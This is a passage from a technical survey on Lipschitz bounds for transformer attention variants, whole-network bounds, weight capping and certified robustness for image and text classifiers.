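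The argument that these blocks are contractive also has two gaps. Mukherjee and colleagues divide L2 attention by the misprinted Euclidean bound, which contains ‖W_Q‖ instead of ‖W_Q‖². This divisor is large enough if ‖W_Q‖ is at most 1, but the proof doesn't cover larger norms. They then multiply the result by a trained number γ and add the input back inside the residual branch. The attention module's bound is therefore 1 + |γ|, and the branch is a contraction only if the surrounding convolutions offset this. The reported scores depend on the same condition, because the series that the models use to estimate probabilities is guaranteed to converge only if the branch is contractive.

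### Scaled cosine similarity

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, control the size of the queries, keys and values by normalizing each one separately:

q = W_Q x / √(‖W_Q x‖² + ε),

and similarly for k and v. The score is τ q·k, which is close to τ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, and the layer multiplies its averages by a second number ν. Both numbers can be fixed or trained.

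The values have to be normalized too. For the tokens (0, r, −r) with unnormalized values, the first token's derivative would be about ⅔·rτ/√ε, which grows without limit as r increases. Normalizing the values gives every output a length of at most ν.

Their Euclidean bound is

(2ν/√ε) · (n(n − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (n − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + n‖W_V‖).

For 128 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵ and all other factors equal to 1, this is about 10 million. The n² is unnecessary. Each normalization has constant 1/√ε, and the queries, keys and values have length at most 1. If no token moves by more than δ, each score changes by at most τ(‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)δ/√ε, and each output by at most

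(ν/√ε) · (‖W_V‖ + τ(‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)) · δ.

This bound holds for any n. Converting it to the Euclidean norm for whole sequences multiplies it by √n, which gives about 10,700 for the same example, roughly a thousandth of the published bound.

The remaining factor 1/√ε cannot be removed from the bound, because if all tokens are at zero and move together, each output moves up to ν‖W_V‖/√ε times as far. As in RMSNorm, the factor is large only for tokens close to zero.

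LipsFormer combines this cosine attention with CenterNorm, residual branches that start with a scale of 0.1 or 0.2, and initial weights set according to their spectral norm. Qi and colleagues guarantee the Lipschitz bound at the start of training. They note that limiting certain scale parameters could preserve it, but they don't do this by default. They aimed for stable training rather than certificates. A small LipsFormer based on the Swin vision transformer reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without learning-rate warmup, and one based on CSwin reached 83.5% with 24 million parameters. These results are for the whole design, so they don't isolate the effect of cosine attention.

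### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extend the idea behind convex potential layers to attention. For a query token x and context tokens y₁, …, yₙ, their layer computes

x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ A yⱼ, with Pⱼ proportional to e^{x·Ayⱼ}.

Because the same matrix A determines the scores and the values, the sum is the gradient, with respect to x, of log Σⱼ e^{x·Ayⱼ}. The layer therefore takes one step of gradient descent on this convex function. Its Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest value of ‖Ay‖² on the domain. If η is at most 2 divided by that value, the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, so the layer never increases distances between queries.

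This constant of 1 holds only on a bounded domain with a fixed context. In self-attention, the tokens are both queries and context, so the layer can increase distances. For example, suppose A = −1, the tokens lie between −1 and 1, and the step is the largest permitted, η = 2. If all tokens equal t, every output is 3t, so shifting all tokens by the same amount shifts each output by three times that amount.

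Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer also has a finite constant with respect to the context. They measure a change in the context by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that tokens have to move to turn one context into the other. They don't state the constant, but following their estimates through gives a factor of e^{4‖A‖R²} for tokens of length at most R. If a change is measured by its most-changed token instead, the three-term argument for dot-product attention gives a bound of

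3 + 2/(‖A‖R²)

for self-attention with the longest permitted step. This bound doesn't depend on n and has no exponential.

Their main theorem covers single-output functions of a query and a context, defined on a closed and bounded domain, with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 in the query and C in the context. A network of these attention layers and convex potential layers can approximate any such function as closely as desired while satisfying the same two bounds. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

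The proof follows the one for residual networks with constant 1. It suffices to show that the class of networks contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and that some member can match the target at any two given points. The first part runs two networks side by side and compares their outputs. This requires two consecutive attention layers for each pair, because one layer has a single set of attention weights. The second part uses an attention layer whose scores are all zero, which computes a plain average over the context. Such averages can distinguish any two different contexts.

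The theorem gives no limit on the number of layers, and the initial linear map and final readout may have large norms as long as the whole function satisfies the limits. Furuya and colleagues report no experiments. They note that each layer's step size depends on how long its input tokens can be, which is hard to estimate deep in a network. Overestimating this length is safe but reduces the step size and therefore the effect of attention.

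An anonymous submission to ICLR 2026 reportedly replaces the explicit gradient step with a proximal map. For a convex function λ and step size η, the proximal map sends an input x to the output u that solves u = x − η∇λ(u). This map never increases distances for any positive η, so the step size no longer depends on a bounded domain, but the layer has to solve an equation.

### Comparing the four routes

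The table uses Euclidean distances between whole sequences of 128 tokens. All matrix norms, τ, ν and d are 1, and ε is 10⁻⁵. The LipschitzNorm value uses the transformer bound that Mukherjee and colleagues state, e^{√3}√(m/n) + 2√6, multiplied by √3 because the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens. The last row assumes tokens of length at most 1 and the longest permitted step, and its bound includes the skip connection.

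| Method | Bound | Growth with n | Main restriction | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attention | 139 | √n·log n | Equal query and key matrices; extra factor A | Best loss 1.008, against 1.017 for dot products |
| LipschitzNorm | 18 | None | Nearly uniform weights in long sequences | Better graph networks with 10 to 30 layers |
| Scaled cosine similarity | 10,700 | √n | Outputs of limited length; large factor near zero | 82.7% on ImageNet with Swin |
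| Gradient step | 46 | √n | Bounded tokens; values tied to scores | None |

In 2021, Kim and colleagues compared L2 attention with dot-product attention in small language models, and Dasoulas and colleagues compared graph attention networks and graph transformers with and without LipschitzNorm. LipschitzNorm has the smallest bound, but this is because it prevents any token from receiving much of the attention. With L2 attention, a token can still give nearly all its attention to itself or to a group of tokens close to it.

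A global Lipschitz constant can be larger than a local one. With 128 tokens and the same matrix norms, L2 attention has a bound of 139 for tokens of any length. The bound for dot-product attention is 24 if the tokens have length at most 1, but rises to 1,243 if they can have length up to 10.

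## Bounds for whole transformers

A pre-norm transformer repeats one block many times. Each block normalizes its tokens, applies attention and adds the result to the skip path. It then normalizes again and does the same with an MLP, a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Write L_norm, L_attention and L_MLP for the Lipschitz constants of the three layers. By the sum and composition rules, the block's constant is at most

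(1 + L_attention·L_norm)(1 + L_MLP·L_norm),

and the network's constant is at most the product over all blocks. Here L_attention only has to hold for tokens that the normalization can produce, so it is finite for dot-product attention. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* proves a general version of this: on bounded inputs of a fixed length, a transformer has a finite constant, at most the product of its blocks' constants.

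### Twelve blocks in numbers

Suppose a transformer has 12 blocks, takes 128 tokens with 768 features each, and uses RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵. The gain γ is 1/√768 for every feature, so normalized tokens have length at most 1. Every weight matrix has norm 1, including the matrix A that determines the attention scores. The MLP has two matrices with a ReLU between them and no biases.

1. The normalization factor is γ/√ε = 0.0361/0.00316, or about 11.4.
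2. The attention factor is about 44, from the published √n bound for tokens of length at most 1.
3. The MLP factor is 1.
4. One block has the bound (1 + 44 × 11.4)(1 + 11.4), or about 6,200.
5. Twelve blocks have the bound 6,200¹², or about 3 × 10⁴⁵.

The usual final normalization would add another factor of 11.4. With the more common gain of 1 and the same matrices, normalized tokens could have length 27.7, and the network's bound would be about 10¹¹⁴.

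Attention has the largest single factor, but normalization contributes more in total because it appears twice in every block. Setting the attention factor to 1 would leave a bound of about 2 × 10²⁶, while setting the normalization factor to 1 would leave 3 × 10²³. The table shows how much some available changes would each reduce the bound if applied alone.

| Change | One block | Twelve blocks |
|---|---|---|
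| None | 6,200 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Sharper attention bound (24 instead of 44) | 3,400 | 2 × 10⁴² |
| Distance measured by the most-changed token | 437 | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Weighted skips, with weight 1/24 on each branch | 31 | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| ε = 0.01 | 23 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The sharper attention bound and the new distance change only how the bound is calculated, while weighted skips and a larger ε change the network itself. The new distance measures the change in a sequence by its most-changed token, which lowers the attention factor to 3. Converting back to Euclidean distance multiplies the bound by √128 ≈ 11.3, but only once for the whole network instead of once per block. Combining the new distance with weighted skips and a larger ε lowers the bound to 0.75.

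The original network also has a much smaller bound if its input tokens are not close to zero. Suppose every token starts with an RMS of at least 1, which is equivalent to a length of at least √768 ≈ 27.7. A normalized token has length at most 1, averaging can't lengthen it, and the matrices have norm 1, so each branch adds a vector of length at most 1. After k branches, every token has length at least 27.7 − k, so the normalization in the next branch has a constant of at most 1/(27.7 − k). This is 0.036 for the first branch and 0.21 for the twenty-fourth, compared with 11.4 in the global bound.

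Multiplying the 24 resulting factors gives a bound of 28 when distance is measured by the most-changed token, or about 315 in the Euclidean norm. The bound of 10⁴⁵ for the same network is much larger mainly because it allows for tokens near zero, which these inputs can never produce, and counts the factor √n in every block.

This argument works only if each branch adds a short vector. If each branch could add a vector of length 4, there would no longer be a guaranteed minimum after seven branches. But a network in which no branch can move a token by more than 1/27.7 of its initial length may be too restricted to be useful.

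### Training with capped weights

Newhouse and colleagues tested how well a transformer can perform when its weights satisfy a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They removed all normalization, limited the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) to an RMS of 1, and used weighted skips. Because they measure vectors by RMS, they measure a matrix by its spectral norm times √(number of inputs/number of outputs).

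After every training step, they brought each matrix's norm back under a chosen cap. Spectral normalization divides the matrix by a multiple of its largest singular value, which also shrinks singular values that were already within the limit. Their method, spectral soft cap, mostly affects the large singular values. It replaces each singular value x by x − αx³ and then applies x + αx³ to the result. For α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, and a value of 0.1 by only 0.0003%.

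This works well with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known spectral norm. An update with norm at most η can raise a matrix's largest singular value by at most η, so one can calculate the α that cancels this growth. The AdamW optimizer provides no such limit. In about 2,400 training runs on small image and text models, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW.

The bound for the whole network takes two passes through the layers. The first pass limits the size of the tokens. If tokens entering a residual connection have RMS at most R, and the branch can multiply this by at most g, the result has RMS at most

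(1 − a)R + a·gR,

where a is 1 divided by the number of residual connections. For an MLP, g is the product of its two matrix norms divided by 1.1289, because the activation is GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) divided by its steepest slope. For attention, g depends on the norms of the value and output matrices.

The second pass uses these sizes to bound the Lipschitz constant. Each residual connection multiplies the bound so far by the usual factor for a weighted skip, (1 − a) + a·L_branch. Attention's Lipschitz constant with respect to the summed changes in queries, keys and values is at most max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where the norms are the largest RMS sizes that the first pass allows. This bound can grow with the square of the token size.

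The published formula for the MLP has a small error because it divides the Lipschitz bound by 1.1289, a division the activation's constant of 1 already includes. GeLU never increases a number's absolute value, so the extra division is correct when bounding the size of a token but not when bounding differences between tokens. Over 12 MLPs, the error is at most a factor of about 4. Weights under spectral normalization also exceeded their cap by around 10%, so a bound calculated from the nominal cap needs a further allowance.

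A three-block model with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly on Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline. The baseline was larger and trained for longer, but it used AdamW and may not have been carefully tuned. The best loss, 1.20, came with a bound of about 6.

The larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token in internet text. The table also includes a LipsFormer-style model that Newhouse and colleagues trained for comparison.

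| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Cap 8, spectral soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Cap 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| LipsFormer, no cap | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Cap 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
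| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the baseline therefore took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The model with a bound of 10 is much weaker than its accuracy alone suggests. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to a perplexity of about 156, compared with 27 for the baseline.

The LipsFormer figure is less reliable than the others because the calculation appears to use the head dimension, 128, where the attention formula requires the number of tokens. The formula is also very loose, as explained in the section on attention variants, so the two problems bias the figure in opposite directions.

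### How to read a bound of 10²⁶⁴

This bound is useless as a certificate. A margin of 10 between the two highest scores would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so even the smallest change a computer could make to one would be far outside the radius.

But the bound only limits the true constant from above, so it isn't evidence that the model is sensitive. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, while the first pass of the algorithm has to allow for much larger values. This suggests that the network stays far from the worst case.

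In a rough calculation with a cap of 16, the value and output matrices can together enlarge a token by a factor of 256, which the built-in factor of 1/3 reduces to 85. The MLP can enlarge a token by a factor of about 227. After averaging with the skip path, one block can multiply the size limit by about 47, so the limit is around 2 × 10¹⁸ before the twelfth attention layer. Each attention layer's Lipschitz bound contains the square of its size limit, and these squares alone multiply to about 10²²⁰.

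Proving a realistic limit on token size would remove much of the excess, but even if every token provably had an RMS of at most 160, the same formulas would still give more than 10¹⁰⁰. The remaining excess would come from assuming that all the large matrices amplify the same change in every layer. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that methods for tightening the product might help, but they didn't apply them.

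The size of a bound also means little without the size of the scores. Dividing every score by 10²⁶⁴ would give this model a bound of 1 but leave its predictions and certified radii unchanged, because its margins would shrink by the same factor.

The weight caps did have practical benefits that don't require a small global bound. The modified network trained stably without layer normalization or the other usual safeguards, whereas the same network without caps diverged. The low activations might also make the model easier to run at lower numerical precision.

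There is some evidence that networks with small bounds are more robust. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers with about 45% accuracy and bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. However, they trained the two with different optimizers and weight constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

### Certified vision transformers

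Lipschitz certificates are usually tested on image classification, where transformers have done poorly. In their 2023 work on LiResNet, Hu and colleagues found that attention was a bigger difficulty than residual connections, which they had expected to be the main one. Replacing the MLP's residual block with a linear one tightened that part of the bound, but the attention layers still limited the network.

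They tried two replacements for dot-product attention. OLSA is a form of self-attention designed to have Lipschitz constant 1. A spatial MLP mixes the image patches with trained weights that don't depend on the image, so it isn't attention in the usual sense. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 36/255, the same radius as in the section on residual blocks.

| Mixing between patches | Feedforward part | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
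|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA | Ordinary | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Spatial MLP | Ordinary | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| Spatial MLP | Linear residual | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| Convolutions (LiResNet) | None | 66.9% | 38.3% |

Removing input-dependent weights raised accuracy by six points on CIFAR-10 and about five on CIFAR-100. The linear residual block raised it by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100. This supports the claim that attention was the larger obstacle, at least for OLSA. Hu and colleagues write that none of the alternatives they tried was competitive, but they list no result for L2 attention. Their comparison also slightly overstates LiResNet's accuracy, which other tables in the same paper give as 66.3% and 37.8% for a model of the stated size.

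A later comparison in *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) includes CertViT, a 2023 method by Gupta and Verma for vision transformers with L2 attention. CertViT starts with a pretrained model and alternates between shrinking its weights and restoring its accuracy. The LipShiFT model is laid out like a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts, which move some of each patch's features to neighbouring patches. The convolutional network in the last row is a 2024 successor to LiResNet and was trained with extra generated images.

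| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT, L2 attention | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT, shifts | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| LiResNet successor, convolutions | 78.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% |

CertViT classified 75.1% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than LipShiFT's 71.8%, but it could certify fewer than half of them. Part of the difference in certified accuracy may come from training, since CertViT adapts a pretrained model while LipShiFT trains with a loss that directly rewards certified margins. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a network with L2 attention would perform under LipShiFT's training method.

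LipShiFT's certified radii may be too large, because Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 minus the dropout rate when they certify images. Dropout switches off random activations during training. The multiplication is justified only if the deployed network scales its activations down by that factor. Common software instead scales the surviving activations up during training and does not rescale them in the deployed network. With that software and a dropout rate of 0.1, the certified radii would be 11% too large.

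The most recent large design, *LipNeXt*, also avoids attention. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) say that attention's Lipschitz constant is not straightforward to control, and they use shifts and orthogonal matrices instead. A shift that wraps around at the image's edges only rearranges numbers, so it preserves all distances. They prove that, with unit stride and the same wrap-around, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve distances are shifts, possibly with a change of sign.

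LipNeXt's optimizer keeps the matrices orthogonal by moving them along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of correcting them after each step. This made it practical to train models with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz classifiers had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 improved by up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz models, and the gains continued as the models grew. The drawback is that a shift moves the same features in the same direction for every image, whereas an attention layer can draw on different positions for different images.

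The newer work is consistent with the 2023 finding, but most of it abandons attention instead of testing it again. Brau and colleagues also know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

### From a radius to a change of words

Ordinary Lipschitz constants don't apply directly to text, as Luo and colleagues note, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can. It can only be replaced by another word, added or removed. A language model first looks up an embedding for each token, and the Lipschitz bound applies from that point on.

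Suppose a text classifier has a certified Euclidean radius r around the embedded sentence. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ moves the input by ‖e − e′‖. The prediction is certain to survive if this distance is below r. If several tokens change by distances d₁, d₂, …, dₖ, the condition is

√(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²) < r.

If r = 1.2 and each substitute is 0.5 away from the original embedding, the certificate covers any five replacements but not six. If the nearest other embedding is 2 away, a certificate with the same radius covers no replacements, although it is still correct for vectors in the embedding space.

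If a change to the input is instead measured by its most-changed token, a guarantee with a radius of 1.2 covers changing every word in the sentence at once, provided that each substitute is less than 1.2 from the original. The condition for changing a single word is no easier to meet, because a network's bound in this norm is at least as large as its bound for a change to one token.

A small Lipschitz constant with respect to the embeddings is meaningful only alongside the distances between words, because both depend on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding and halving the first layer's weights can leave all predictions unchanged. This halves the constant and doubles the radius, but it also doubles the distances between words. Capping the embeddings at an RMS of 1, as Newhouse and colleagues do, at least ensures that replacing a token never changes its embedding by more than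 2 in RMS.

Even their model with a bound of 10 would certify very little. They measure the output by RMS as well, and a language model has one score for every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary is GPT-2's, with 50,257 tokens, an RMS change of 1 could consist of a change of 224 in a single score. A margin of 10 then gives a radius of

10/(√2 × 224 × 10) ≈ 0.003.

Two perpendicular embeddings with an RMS of 1 are 1.41 apart in the same units. So the certificate would not cover swapping two words with such embeddings unless the margin were about 450 times as large.

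Insertions and deletions don't fit into this framework well. Deleting the first word of a sentence moves every later word to a new position, so the embeddings of the two sentences can be far apart. The sentences also differ in length, so the Euclidean distance between their embeddings is undefined unless they are padded to the same length. LipsLev, the method of *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), certifies convolutional text classifiers using edit distance instead, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. If each edit can reduce the margin by at most G, a margin of M withstands any number of edits below M/G.

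Discrete inputs also have an advantage, because one can test every small change. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 50 permitted substitutes, there are 1,000 versions with one word replaced, and running the classifier on all of them gives an exact answer without a Lipschitz bound. If every word may change, there are 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴, and some kind of bound becomes necessary.

Some word replacements should change a classifier's label. Embeddings often place words with opposite meanings close together because such words appear in similar contexts. If "good" and "bad" are within the certified radius of each other, a sentiment classifier must give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label, so one of the labels would be wrong even though the certificate is valid.
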